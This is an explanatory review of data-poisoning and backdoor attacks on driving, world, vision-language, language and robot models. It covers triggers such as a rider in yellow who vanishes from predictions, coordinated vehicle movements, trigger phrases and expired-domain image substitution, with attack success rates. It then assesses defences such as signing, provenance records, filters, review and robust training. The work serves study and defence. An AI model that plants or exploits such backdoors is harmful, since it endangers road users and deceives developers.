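Someone who publishes a finished model has much more control, because nobody else sees how they trained it. In *When the World Lies*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) poisoned only a world model. They then used clean data to build new controllers on top of it, as an unsuspecting developer would. In simulated control tasks that did not involve driving, the trigger steered the controller towards the attacker's chosen action in up to 100% of the steps when it was present. The controllers kept at least about 75% of their success on ordinary tasks, so a careful developer might have noticed the loss in the worst cases.

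### Early attacks on single tasks

The first poisoning experiments on driving software each targeted one task. Chen and colleagues describe attacks on lane detectors in which a fixed pattern in the image made the detector misplace the lane. Another attack poisoned a trajectory-prediction model so that it mispredicted a car's path when that car drove in a particular way.

Later triggers were harder to recognise as triggers. *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (2024) used ordinary physical objects to set off a backdoor in a vision-language driving model. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Liao, Cao and colleagues, 2025) attacked lane detectors with triggers that look like a natural part of the scene. *CIS-BA* (2025) attacked object detectors, using the way two objects interact as the trigger.

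Many known attacks on lidar don't involve poisoning. Gupta and Passerone describe experiments in which researchers placed 3D-printed objects in a scene and detectors classified them as vehicles. The training data stayed the same, so these experiments show weaknesses in the trained detector, not the effect of bad data.

A misplaced lane or a wrong prediction doesn't always cause an accident, because other parts of the software may compensate. Attacks on end-to-end models give a better measure of the danger, but only if the model controls the car during the test.

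### Other vehicles' movements as a trigger

Chen and colleagues presented an attack at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, that is triggered by a coordinated movement of other vehicles. They tested it on models that were trained by offline reinforcement learning and drove in MetaDrive, a simulator. They poisoned 10% of the training data, changing both the recorded actions and the rewards. In one version, when two cars pass the model's car at the same moment, the model turns sharply left.

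The table shows how many of 100 simulated journeys ended without the car reaching its destination. Each range covers three movement patterns.

| Route | Clean model | Poisoned model, no trigger | Poisoned model, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0% | 0% | 90–100% |
| Medium | 23% | 15–34% | 73–100% |
| Hard | 18% | 21–33% | 56–100% |

On easy routes, the backdoor had almost no visible effect until the trigger appeared, but on hard routes the poisoned models failed somewhat more often even without the trigger. Raising the poisoning rate above 10% made the attack more reliable but reduced performance in normal traffic.

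The attack also needed many recordings that showed the correct response to harmless manoeuvres resembling the trigger, such as a single car overtaking. Without these recordings, the models reacted to the harmless manoeuvres too, and between 78% and 100% of those journeys failed, compared with at most 13% when the recordings were included. The researchers used as many of these recordings as poisoned ones, so the attacker had to supply about twice the amount of data given by the poisoning rate.

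Chen and colleagues report that the attack succeeded with all three training methods they compared, but the results were weaker for imitation, which is how most driving models learn. On easy routes, the imitation model failed to reach its destination in 33% of journeys without the trigger and 90% with it. On hard routes, it failed in 35% without the trigger and 31% with it, although its path still changed when the trigger appeared.

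The models received measurements from the simulator instead of camera images. A real car would have to perceive the other vehicles' movements accurately enough for the trigger to work, and the experiment doesn't test this.

### A vision-language model with a hidden answer

*Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, April 2026) describes an attack on DriveVLM, a model that answers written questions about images from a car's cameras. The trigger combines graffiti in the scene with a question in a language other than the one used in most of the training data. When both are present, the model gives an answer that the attacker chose in advance.

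| Poisoning rate | Attack success, smaller model | Attack success, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 75% | 75% |
| 5% | 85% | 95% |
| 10% | 100% | 100% |

Without the trigger, the smaller model gave the attacker's answer in at most 0.56% of tests, and the larger one never did.

All the success rates are multiples of 5%, which is consistent with 20 triggered tests at each poisoning rate. If so, 75% means 15 successes out of 20, and the true rate could easily be anywhere between about 50% and 90%. Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more vulnerable, based on average success rates of 90.0% for the larger model and 86.7% for the smaller one. With 20 tests at each poisoning rate, those averages would represent 54 and 52 successes out of 60.

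The researchers also emphasise that the backdoor improved the model's ordinary answers, but the scores were mixed. On BLEU-1, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, the smaller model's score rose from 62.0 to between 63.5 and 65.5. ROUGE-L and CIDEr, which also measure similarity to the reference, fell slightly at every poisoning rate and for both model sizes. The results support the claim that ordinary scores wouldn't expose the attack, but they don't show that poisoning makes the model better.

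Most of the effect came from the language of the question. The language alone made the attack succeed in 85% of tests on the smaller model and 95% on the larger. With graffiti alone, the averages were 30% and 12%. An attacker who painted a wall would therefore usually fail without some influence over the text that the model receives. The experiment measured written answers and did not test whether a car using such a model would drive differently.

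### BadDreamer: a rider who disappears

The attacks by Chen and Wang pair a trigger with a wrong action or answer. BadDreamer, which Shuai and colleagues released in June 2026, instead changes what a video world model predicts. It targeted an open-source system made up of VaViM, a video world model that predicts the next few frames from the front camera, and VaVAM, a planner that chooses a path using VaViM's internal representation of the predicted future.

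The researchers fine-tuned VaViM on short windows from nuScenes, each with four observed frames and four future frames. In the poisoned windows, an oncoming delivery rider dressed in yellow appears in the observed frames. The future frames come unchanged from the original recording, which never contained the rider. VaViM therefore learned to predict that such a rider vanishes and leaves a clear road.

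They then kept VaViM fixed and trained the planner on unaltered paths, so an audit of those paths would have found nothing wrong. The only fault in the poisoned windows is that a frame with a rider is followed by one with an empty road. The future frames are genuine footage, so they would have passed inspection on their own.

In the main test, the rider was visible in all four observed frames. The researchers counted an end-to-end failure if the rider was missing from all four predicted frames and the planner drove on when it should have slowed down or stopped.

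| Training data for the world model | Rider disappears | Planner drives on | Both (end-to-end failure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| 2.5% poisoned | 86.2% | 83.8% | 70.0% |
| 5% poisoned | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% |

A broader test included windows that showed the rider in only part of the observed footage. The end-to-end failure rate was 5.7% for the clean model, 61.2% with 2.5% poisoning and 64.8% with 5% poisoning. The rider was therefore a less reliable trigger when visible only briefly, though the poisoned models still failed in most cases.

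The poisoned models scored better than the clean one on ordinary quality measures. FID, which measures how much generated frames differ statistically from real ones, fell from 29.5 for the clean model to 23.1 and 22.8 for the poisoned ones. The planner's path error on unaltered scenes also fell slightly. These improvements may only reflect differences between training runs, but a developer who relied on the scores would have chosen a poisoned model.

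### How strong the BadDreamer evidence is

Shuai and colleagues don't state how many triggered tests they ran. Their appendix lists 14 validation windows for the attack at 2.5% and 28 at 5%, but a rate of 70.0% isn't possible with either number. All nine percentages in the table except 90.3% fit a total of 80 tests, which would mean 10, 56 and 69 end-to-end failures.

If there were 80 independent tests, chance couldn't plausibly explain the rise from 12.5% to 70.0%. But the tests may not be independent. If they came from a few dozen windows, many would nearly repeat the same street and rider, and the results would be weaker evidence about other streets.

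The poisoning rates are also slightly uncertain. The training set had 28,130 windows, and each pass through the data included 853 poisoned windows in one version and 1,707 in the other. Those numbers are 2.5% and 5% of the training and validation sets combined (34,149 windows), but about 3% and 6% of the training set alone.

The clean model's results fit the explanation that the planner drove on because the rider had disappeared. The planner drove on in about two thirds of the tests in which the rider vanished, but in only about 6% of the others. At 2.5% poisoning, however, the planner drove on in every test in which the rider remained in at least one predicted frame, which was 13.8% of tests.

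One possible reason is that the test for disappearance is strict. A rider missing from three of the four predicted frames would still count as present, although the planner would have had little warning. Another possibility is that poisoning damaged VaViM's internal representation, which the planner works from, even where the generated video still showed a rider. Either way, checking the generated video for missing people would not have caught every dangerous case.

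The measure of unsafe driving is broad. When the correct response was to yield, any path that ended at least 1.0 (presumably metres) ahead of the starting point counted as driving on, so a car that braked hard but rolled just over a metre would count as a failure. Because the test was open-loop, it doesn't show how many of these paths would have ended in a collision or whether the planner would have braked a moment later.

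Shuai and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment covers only one system, one front camera and one type of trigger. It also relies on edited images, so the poisoned VaViM may have learned to react partly to traces of the editing. A test with a real rider in yellow would show how much of the effect remains without those traces.

### Riders who only resemble the trigger

The most revealing result for rare scenarios involves road users that the attack wasn't meant to affect. Shuai and colleagues tested the model with 5% poisoning on a delivery rider dressed in blue and on a yellow bicycle. The end-to-end failure rate was 24.6% for the blue rider and 31.4% for the yellow bicycle, compared with 86.2% for the rider in yellow.

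The researchers present these figures as evidence that the backdoor is specific to its trigger, and it does respond much more strongly to the yellow rider. But the system also keeps driving towards roughly one in four blue riders, which is dangerous too, and its developer could see this failure without ever encountering the trigger.

The paper doesn't report the clean model's failure rates for the blue rider or the yellow bicycle. If both were 12.5%, the same as for the yellow rider, poisoning roughly doubled the rate for the blue rider and multiplied it by 2.5 for the bicycle. But if the clean model already failed in 30% of the bicycle tests, poisoning would have barely raised that rate.

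Traces left by image editing could also explain part of the result. The researchers inserted the blue rider into the scenes in the same way as the yellow one. If VaViM had partly learned that inserted objects vanish, the blue rider would vanish more often than a real rider in blue. Running the clean model on the same images, and both models on recordings of real cyclists, would distinguish between these explanations.

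If the side effect is real, the same transfer that helps models with rare cases also caused something false learned about one kind of rider to be applied to others. Chen and colleagues saw the same tendency when a single overtaking car triggered a backdoor meant to require two. They suppressed this tendency with correct examples of similar manoeuvres. Shuai and colleagues don't describe any such examples for other riders.

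As with other failures in rare scenarios, average scores would hardly register this damage.

### Whether the count or the share matters

Most poisoning experiments report the percentage of training examples that were poisoned. If an attack's success depends on that percentage, a developer can dilute the attack by collecting more clean data. If it depends on the number of poisoned examples, more clean data doesn't help, and a larger dataset with more contributors gives an attacker more opportunities to insert them.

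Experiments on image models often suggest that a backdoor works only if a minimum percentage of the training data is poisoned. In *CIS-BA*, the attack's success rate levelled off once the poisoning rate exceeded 0.9%. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), which tested general vision-language models, found that image triggers that worked poorly at 1% became reliable at about 5%. In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026), backdoors failed completely at 0.1% but could work at 1%.

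These results can't separate the effect of the poisoning rate from the effect of the number of poisoned examples, because raising the rate from 1% to 5% in a dataset of fixed size also multiplies that number by five. BadDreamer applies both of its poisoning rates to the same set of clean windows, so it has the same limitation.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested separately how the number of poisoned documents and their share of the training data affect an attack. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

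The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. In fine-tuning, the attack's success also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000.

Implanting the backdoor took more poisoned examples when many of them appeared in the same training batch. The researchers suggest that the attack's success depends on how many separate updates contain poisoned data. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

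Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) also found in *SilentCall* that whether a language model learned a backdoor depended on the number of poisoned examples, and that too large a share of them in the training data made the backdoor activate without its trigger.

The number of poisoned examples probably matters because clean data contain no evidence against the backdoor. If a trigger phrase never appears in ordinary text, a million more ordinary documents don't teach the model that the phrase is harmless, and the poisoned examples remain the only ones that show what should follow it.

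An attack on a whole scenario is different because genuine clips of the scenario contradict the false ones. Its effect therefore depends on the share of false clips within that scenario, as in the theory of small groups.

BadDreamer probably lies between these cases. A delivery rider in yellow is unusual, but a large driving dataset contains other riders who stay in view from one frame to the next. More recordings of those riders might weaken the false lesson or only teach the model to treat the yellow rider as an exception. An experiment could test this by keeping the number of poisoned windows fixed and separately varying the number of ordinary windows and the number of genuine riders.

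Whether an attack needs a fixed share or a fixed number of poisoned clips would make a large practical difference. In a dataset of 4 million clips, 2.5% is 100,000 clips, which would be difficult to add unnoticed. Under a fixed-count rule, about 850 clips would be enough, or only 0.02% of the dataset. The language-model results make the smaller number plausible, but they come from text and simple target behaviours. A driving model has to recognise its trigger from different distances and in different light, which could require more examples.

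### Robots poisoned with a few demonstrations

Robotics provides closer evidence, because robots also learn actions from demonstrations. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (November 2026), Huang, Chen and colleagues poisoned 1% of the demonstrations for four vision-language-action models, or five out of 500 in simulation and two for every 200 clean ones on a real robot arm. The poisoned demonstrations were meant to make the robot ignore its instructions whenever a certain object was present and place that object on a plate.

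Their method completed the attacker's task in 78.2% of simulated trials on average, compared with 15.5% for the best of the simpler attacks. To reach such a high rate, the attacker had to control more than the data. In one set of tasks, the full method succeeded in 86.4% of trials. Success fell to 68.8% when the researchers trained on the clean and poisoned demonstrations together in the usual way, still using a trigger they had prepared with access to the model's internals. With an unprepared trigger, it was 20.4%.

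The simpler attacks were much better at causing failure than at controlling what the robot did instead. With the trigger present, two of them made the robot fail its original task in 70% to 94% of trials on average, depending on the model. Clean models failed in 6% to 32% of trials. In tests of the full method on the real arm, the robot completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 trials and failed its original task in 72. Some of those failures would have happened anyway, because the clean robot failed in 37.5% of its trials.

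Disruption is the more relevant measure for driving. A robot has to approach, grasp, lift and place an object to complete the attacker's task, while a car can cause a crash by not braking. An attacker who only wants a crash may therefore need less poisoned data or less access than one who wants a precise manoeuvre.

*!Imperio, smolVLA* (2026), a smaller study with a real robot, found a similar effect. When the robot's instructions contained a trigger word, a single poisoned episode reduced its success rate, and three stopped it from completing the task at all. Without the trigger word, its success rate stayed at about 50%.

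These experiments show that an attack can succeed with a handful of poisoned demonstrations, but they don't show that the number of poisoned demonstrations matters more than their share of the dataset. The robot datasets were small, so a few demonstrations made up a noticeable percentage. Each demonstration also contains many successive images and actions, so five demonstrations provide far more than five training examples.

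### Damage to rare scenarios without a trigger

Few published experiments measure whether poisoning can make a driving model generally worse in a rare scenario. Chen et al., Wang et al. and Shuai et al. all report how the model behaves when a trigger appears and how well it drives in ordinary conditions. A model could pass both kinds of test and still have become worse at handling wheelchair users or fallen motorcycle riders.

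The term "untargeted" can hide this gap. *State Backdoor* calls its goal untargeted, meaning that the attacker accepts any kind of failure once the trigger is present. Huang, Chen and colleagues use the word similarly. Neither use refers to a model that fails on natural examples of a scenario.

Experiments on images, text and census records have tested poisoning attacks that target one group and use no trigger, and they show that some groups are vulnerable and others resistant. In driving, errors can accumulate from one moment to the next and other parts of the software can correct them, which those experiments don't cover. Research on poisoned demonstrations is very recent. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025), a study of imitation learning, claims to be the first analysis of attacks that leave the recorded actions correct.

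A backdoor and an attack on a scenario are harder to tell apart on the road than in a laboratory. Some delivery riders wear yellow, so a car with the BadDreamer backdoor could encounter its trigger without any attacker nearby. An investigator could easily mistake the resulting failure for a shortage of delivery riders in the training data, and collecting more clips of them would leave the poisoned clips in place.

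*Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that one poisoned video generator can produce many poisoned training examples for models that never saw the original attack. For example, if developers used a model like the poisoned VaViM to generate rare scenes with cyclists, some of the cyclists could disappear from the training clips. BadDreamer didn't test this, because its planner received the world model's internal representation and didn't train on generated videos.

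A direct experiment would poison clips of one rare scenario without adding a trigger. It would then compare the resulting model with one trained on clean data, in closed-loop tests of that scenario, similar scenarios and ordinary driving. If poisoning raised the failure rate in the poisoned scenario from 10% to 30%, about 60 tests of each model would usually be enough to detect the increase. If the scenario makes up 0.01% of the data, a random sample would need about 600,000 clips to include 60 examples, so the researchers would have to select or stage the test scenes.

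## Tests of provenance and integrity checks

A developer can look for false data at every step from the camera to the finished model. Each check finds some faults and misses others. Much of the experimental evidence comes from web images, 3D shapes and simple controllers, so it applies to driving models only indirectly.

### Signing clips at the sensor

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing one pixel in an image produces a different code, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same code. To sign a file, a device combines the file's hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm which device signed the file and that nobody has changed it since.

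If cameras signed every frame as they recorded it, a developer could detect later edits. In the BadDreamer attack, Shuai and colleagues inserted a rider into recorded frames, and the edited frames would no longer match their signatures. But the check works only if the developer also rejects unsigned footage, which would exclude older recordings and most web video.

Which device signs the data also matters. *BADControl* (Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) describes an attacker who gains control of the data loggers in test vehicles and adds small errors to the measurements. A logger that signs its own output would sign these false measurements. Signing inside the sensor prevents this, but a badly calibrated sensor still signs wrong data.

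A valid signature doesn't show that the scene was genuine. Gupta and Passerone describe attacks that use electronic displays to show cars a fake pedestrian or speed limit. A camera that filmed such a display would sign an accurate recording of it. An attacker could also drive on the wrong side of traffic cones, record the manoeuvre with an approved camera and submit the clip with a valid signature.

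The signature also does not cover the label, which an annotator adds later. If the annotator marks a tram as a bus, the image still passes the check. The annotator can sign the label too, but this only identifies who added it and does not verify that it is correct.

*AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and other American, Australian, British and New Zealand agencies, recommends content credentials, which are signed records of a file's origin and edits. It notes that these records can't establish whether the content is true.

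### Hashes and lineage records

Engineers cut recordings into clips, resize the images and correct labels. Each of these legitimate changes produces a new hash, so the sensor's signature no longer matches. A lineage record links the edited clip to the signed original by listing every version, what changed and who changed it.

The NSA recommends that whoever changes a file sign the new version, and that the provenance record only allow additions, so that nobody can alter past entries unnoticed. Any cropped or flipped copy the developer keeps should get its own entry. If the database fails its certificate check at the start of a training run, the developer should stop the run and audit the data.

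Provenance tests and integrity checks catch an intruder who replaces files in storage, but not an authorised annotator who adds a false label, because that label has a complete and valid history.

A provenance record becomes useful once someone finds a false clip by other means. The developer can then look up all other data from the same annotator, vehicle or supplier, retrain the model without it and compare the two models. For generated clips, the record also has to identify the generator and the data it learned from. Otherwise, a developer who discovers that a video world model makes cyclists disappear can't tell which training clips that model produced.

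### Fixed copies of web data

Many large image collections are lists of web addresses and captions, because storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage their creators from distributing the images themselves. Each user downloads the images separately, possibly years later. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how an attacker could exploit the delay. Some of the addresses belong to domains whose registration has expired, so anyone can buy the domain and put a different image at the old address.

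"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" calculated that $60 would have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million. The researchers bought a few expired domains for each of ten datasets and counted the visitors, without serving any false images. Over six months, they recorded more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned.

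In "Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical", researchers replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of LAION-400M, in their own copy of the dataset. A model newly trained on that copy misclassified a chosen image in 60% of attempts. The researchers left the captions unchanged because someone who buys an expired domain can replace the images hosted there but not their captions in the dataset.

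Hashes would prevent this substitution. The dataset's creators publish a hash for each original image, and the download program discards any image that doesn't match. But this also discards many harmless images, as Carlini and colleagues found with a collection of 3.3 million images from 2018. Five years later, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites had resized, cropped or re-encoded many of the others. Checking hashes would therefore have left a third of the collection, and a scenario with 30 images might have kept about ten.

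Some hashes tolerate small changes to an image, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to pass them. Some users also skip the check. Two older face datasets came with hashes, but only one of the six most popular download programs for each verified them.

The simplest protection is to download the data once, keep that copy and record a hash for every file. This prevents anyone from substituting images later, but anything false in the first download stays. Hashing each file separately also lets a developer delete a clip, for example after a privacy request, and still check the rest.

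A list of links to dashcam videos would have a similar weakness. An attacker could upload staged or edited clips before the dataset's creators compile the list, although they couldn't take over a large video platform by buying an expired domain. A hash recorded when the list is compiled would match the false clip, so checking it later wouldn't expose the attack. Hashes may also differ between two downloads of the same unaltered clip, because platforms store videos in several resolutions and formats.

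Delaying the use of new data can help when the public is likely to notice false content. Wikipedia publishes copies of its articles on a known schedule, and Carlini and colleagues estimate that well-timed edits could have poisoned 6.5% of the articles in a copy. They suggest holding each copy for a day while moderators correct it, since editors reverse about 90% of malicious edits within a day but only about half within five minutes. A developer could also hold new dashcam videos, but few viewers would have reason to report a plausible clip of someone driving badly past roadworks.

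Another proposal is to trust an image and its caption only if they appear on many independent websites. This works better for common objects than for rare events, which may have only one recording. Copies of that recording on other sites add no independent evidence.

The researchers looked for signs that someone had already carried out their attack and found none. In one collection, the only suspicious domain served advertisements. In LAION-400M, 183 million images had changed since the dataset's release, so they could inspect only a sample of the domains. Their search covered image collections, so it doesn't show whether anyone has poisoned driving data.

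### Models from other developers

Many developers start from a checkpoint, a trained model that someone else has published. A matching hash confirms that they downloaded the publisher's file, but it doesn't show how the publisher trained the model. The publisher may have used false data or deliberately added a backdoor.

Training on clean data afterwards doesn't reliably remove such faults, as BadDreamer and the attack by Riaño and colleagues showed.

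The NSA advises developers to demand a formal certificate that a model's training data contained no known compromised material. Because the certificate covers only material the publisher knows about, a publisher who has never looked for poisoned data could sign it honestly. A description of the filters the publisher used, with test results, would be stronger evidence. The NSA also recommends asking for this, but acknowledges that nobody can yet prescribe a precise method for filtering data at this scale.

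### Cross-checks between sensors and labels

A developer can compare sources that should agree. If a camera shows a pedestrian but the lidar detects only a flat panel in the same place, the pedestrian may be a picture on a display. If a labelled box moves in a way that no vehicle could, the label is probably wrong. Justo Miro and colleagues found misplaced boxes this way.

Cross-checks could also expose BadDreamer's edited clips. The original nuScenes recordings include lidar, which would contain no points for the rider the attackers inserted. A program that tracks objects from frame to frame could also flag a rider who disappears when nothing blocks the view, though it would need to allow for riders who pass behind a van. A dataset with only one camera has no second sensor to check the footage against.

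An attacker who keeps the sources consistent can pass these tests. Gupta and Passerone describe the frustum attack, which places false lidar points where they agree with what the camera sees. Researchers used it to deceive working detectors, not to poison training data, but a recording made during such an attack would also look consistent.

Agreement is even weaker evidence when one source has learned from the other, which is why AutoVDC's automatic label checks can overlook consistent errors.

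Bad driving can pass every cross-check. When a driver swings into oncoming traffic to get around cones, the cameras, lidar and motion sensors all record the manoeuvre correctly, so their data agree. Recognising the driving as bad requires judging how the driver should have behaved.

### Filters that remove unusual clips

Outlier detection looks for clips that differ from the rest of the data, so it needs no prior knowledge of the attack. The NSA recommends using it before training to remove suspicious examples. In the same guidance, the agency tells developers to make their data representative and to deal with edge cases, but it doesn't explain how to keep a filter from deleting those cases.

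The conflict is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose that a dataset has 1 million clips, of which 300 are genuine clips of a rare scenario and 50 are poisoned. A filter flags 99% of the poisoned clips, 50% of the rare ones and 1% of the ordinary ones:

| Type of clip | Number in the dataset | Number flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 50 | about 50 |
| Genuine and rare | 300 | 150 |
| Ordinary | 999,650 | about 9,997 |
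| Total | 1,000,000 | about 10,200 |

Only 0.5% of the flagged clips are poisoned. Deleting every flagged clip would remove nearly all of the poison, but also half of the rare data. Losing that data could matter a great deal, since adding clips of scarce scenarios clearly reduced errors in the Li Auto experiment. The deleted ordinary clips hardly matter because they are 1% of a large supply.

The example favours the filter by assuming that poisoned clips stand out more than rare ones. If the attacker's clips show the same rare scenario with a bad manoeuvre, the filter might flag half of the poisoned clips and half of the genuine ones. The developer would then delete 25 poisoned clips and 150 genuine ones. This would halve the scenario's training data from 350 clips to 175, and poisoned clips would still make up 14% of it.

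A filter can also miss poisoned clips of common scenes. If the attacker adds an inconspicuous trigger to lane-keeping clips, each may look more typical than a genuine clip of a fallen motorcycle rider.

### Human review and filtering by source

The developer could have people review the clips the filter flags instead of deleting them all. At one minute per clip, reviewing 10,200 clips would take 170 hours. If the reviewers made no mistakes, they would remove almost all the poisoned clips and keep all 150 flagged rare clips. A random sample of the same size would probably contain no more than one poisoned clip, so the filter makes review about 100 times as productive.

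Real reviewers would miss some poisoned clips. They would see about one for every 200 harmless clips, so it would be tempting to approve clips without looking closely. Some poisoned clips also look normal to a careful person. If reviewers recognised 80% of the poisoned clips, about ten would remain in the dataset and would still make up 3% of the clips of the rare scenario.

When the developer can identify the rare scenario, it may be better to review all of its clips and ignore the filter. In the example, that means reviewing 350 clips, which takes about six hours. The review would cover every poisoned clip aimed at that scenario, including those that don't look unusual, but it would miss false clips placed among ordinary driving and clips that the developer's search failed to assign to the scenario.

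Developers can filter data by source without having to recognise each poisoned clip. Suppose that all 50 poisoned clips came from a supplier that provided 10,000 clips, including 30 of the genuine rare ones. Rejecting the supplier would remove all the poisoned clips, but it would also shrink the dataset by 1% and remove 10% of the genuine rare clips. The loss could be larger, because developers may turn to outside suppliers specifically for rare clips. If this supplier had provided 200 of the 300 genuine rare clips, rejecting it would remove two thirds of them.

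The method works only if the lineage record is accurate and the attacker uses few sources. An attacker who submits one clip through each of 50 accounts, or who has compromised the developer's own vehicles, leaves no single supplier to reject.

A less drastic option is to compare the driving in clips from different sources. If most drivers pass the cones on the left but nearly every clip from one supplier shows them passing on the right, someone should look at that supplier's clips. The explanation may be harmless. For example, the supplier may work in a country where people drive on the other side of the road. This comparison requires enough clips of the same situation from several sources, which may not exist for a very rare scenario.

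### Diluting the poison with more data

NSA also recommends adding clean data so that the model "forgets" the poisoned examples, but only when there are few of them. One way to add clean data is augmentation, which creates new examples by slightly changing existing ones.

Augmentation can reduce the share of poisoned examples only if the developer applies it selectively to clean ones. Adding a flipped or cropped copy of every clip in a dataset doubles the number of poisoned clips too, so their share stays the same. Even a smaller share may not help against a backdoor if its success depends more on the number of poisoned examples, as Souly and colleagues found for language models.

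*Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks over Augmented 3D Point Cloud* (Lazrag, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues, 2026) tested whether generated data removes poisoning. The paper is about automated vehicles, but its experiment used ModelNet, a collection of computer-designed 3D objects, rather than a driving dataset. A classifier had to distinguish two types of object. The attack deleted a random half of the points from some training examples of one type and left their labels unchanged.

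In one version, the classifier trained on the original and poisoned shapes. In the other, the researchers first trained a generator on the partly poisoned shapes and then used its output as the classifier's examples of the attacked type. The training sets were equally large. The paper divides the additional misses by all 600 test objects, but only 300 of them belonged to the attacked type. The table therefore shows the additional misses as a share of those 300:

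| Poisoning rate | Original and poisoned shapes | Generated shapes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4% | 12.8% |
| 20% | 5.6% | 24.0% |
| 40% | 11.6% | 35.2% |

The generator therefore made the damage three to five times as large. This contradicts the idea that a generator cleans the data by learning only what most examples have in common. It supports the concern that a poisoned video world model could spread its faults through the clips it generates.

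The experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary augmentation, such as flipping images, which the researchers didn't test. It also doesn't test NSA's advice directly, because the generated shapes replaced the originals instead of outnumbering the poisoned ones. Deleting half the points is a crude form of damage with no hidden trigger, and a network trained on incomplete shapes may simply generate worse shapes.

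Lazrag and colleagues also estimate that the attack with the highest poisoning rate would have a 13% chance of affecting a vehicle's decisions with generated data and a 4% chance without it. These estimates come from a diagram of how a vehicle's functions depend on each other, and experts chose many of its probabilities. The test did not use a vehicle or a driving model.

The NSA also recommends training several models and combining their outputs by vote. If five models are each trained on data from different suppliers, one poisoned supplier can corrupt only one vote. The drawback is that each model has fewer examples of rare scenarios, since 300 clips divided among five models leave only 60 for each.

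### Training methods that limit the damage

Burbano and colleagues tested two defences that work during training and don't require finding the false data. They tested them on the simple controllers that carry out a planned path or keep a set distance from the car ahead, not on neural networks. Engineers often use recorded driving to choose the few numbers that determine how strongly such a controller reacts.

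The attack changes the recordings slightly so that the trained controller overreacts to one rhythm of speeding up and slowing down. An attacker driving ahead then follows that rhythm until the victim's car hits the vehicle in front of it. In simulation, the poisoned controllers crashed in every test in which the attacker accelerated hard enough, while clean controllers never crashed.

Regularisation, the simpler defence, penalises strong reactions when the program chooses the controller's settings. The researchers measured how much each controller could amplify a disturbance at the frequency it amplified most. The table converts their decibel figures to multiples, where 1 means no amplification. PID and LQR are two standard types of controller.

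| Task and controller | Poisoned, no defence | Poisoned, with regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping distance, PID | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Keeping distance, LQR | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Keeping in lane, PID | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Keeping in lane, LQR | 1.9 | 1.0 |

Regularisation helped in three cases but had no effect in the worst one. In the LQR method, the penalty applies to intermediate quantities, so the final settings can still produce a strong reaction. The figures also show only the best result from a range of penalty strengths. A very strong penalty pushes all of a PID controller's settings towards zero, which makes the controller immune to the attack but useless for driving. The comparison doesn't include how well the regularised controllers drove.

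The stronger defence is robust optimisation, which the researchers developed for LQR controllers. It assumes that the collected data *D* differ from the true data by an unknown error *Δ*, and that no single value is wrong by more than *ε*. The program then chooses the controller settings *K* that

minimise cost(*K*), subject to gain(*K*, *D* + *Δ*) ≤ *γ* for every *Δ* whose values all lie between −*ε* and *ε*.

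Here, the cost measures ordinary performance, and the gain is the largest amplification at any rhythm. The condition covers infinitely many possible datasets, but the researchers proved that a single matrix condition can replace it, which makes the problem solvable. The resulting controller can't amplify any rhythm by more than *γ*, whichever values the attacker changed. In several simulations with this defence, the attacker could no longer cause a crash.

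The guarantee holds only if the engineer sets *ε* high enough to allow for the size of the attacker's changes. In one test, the attacker changed 10% of the data by at most 0.04% of the largest recorded value, and the worst amplification was 1.1. With changes of up to 0.1%, it was 2.5.

The proof also relies on a linear model of the vehicle with a few variables. A driving network has millions or billions of parameters, and inserting a rider changes some pixels completely. A limit high enough to allow such changes would include so many datasets that probably no useful network could satisfy the condition for all of them. The method can therefore protect the controller at the end of the system, but it wouldn't stop a poisoned planner from giving that controller a dangerous path.

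### Inspecting the trained model

After training, a developer can search the model for hidden behaviour. For a simple controller, this search can be complete, because an engineer can calculate the controller's response to every input frequency and would see the peak that the attack creates. No such calculation covers every scene a driving network might encounter, so inspectors have to search for triggers or look for unusual patterns in the network's internal activity.

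Burbano and colleagues tested their poisoned controllers with Acero, a program that controls another car and searches for manoeuvres that cause a crash. They ran it 30 times on each controller, for a total of more than 15 hours per controller. It found one crash with the PID controller and none with the LQR controller.

Acero failed because at each moment it chose the action that brought a collision closest, while the trigger requires the attacker to let the gap grow before closing it suddenly. A search for backdoors in a driving model could fail in the same way if it assumes that danger increases steadily, or if it tests coloured patches when the real trigger is a type of rider.

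When a search for triggers finds none, that is weak evidence that the model is clean. Finding a trigger is much more informative, because the developer can test it repeatedly and then look for the training clips that made the model respond to it.

### Tests on held-out rare scenes

The last check before release is to test the model on rare scenes that it hasn't trained on. This is the only check that measures the model's behaviour directly, so it can reveal failures caused by missing data, wrong labels, bad driving in the training data or an attack, although it doesn't identify which of these was the cause.

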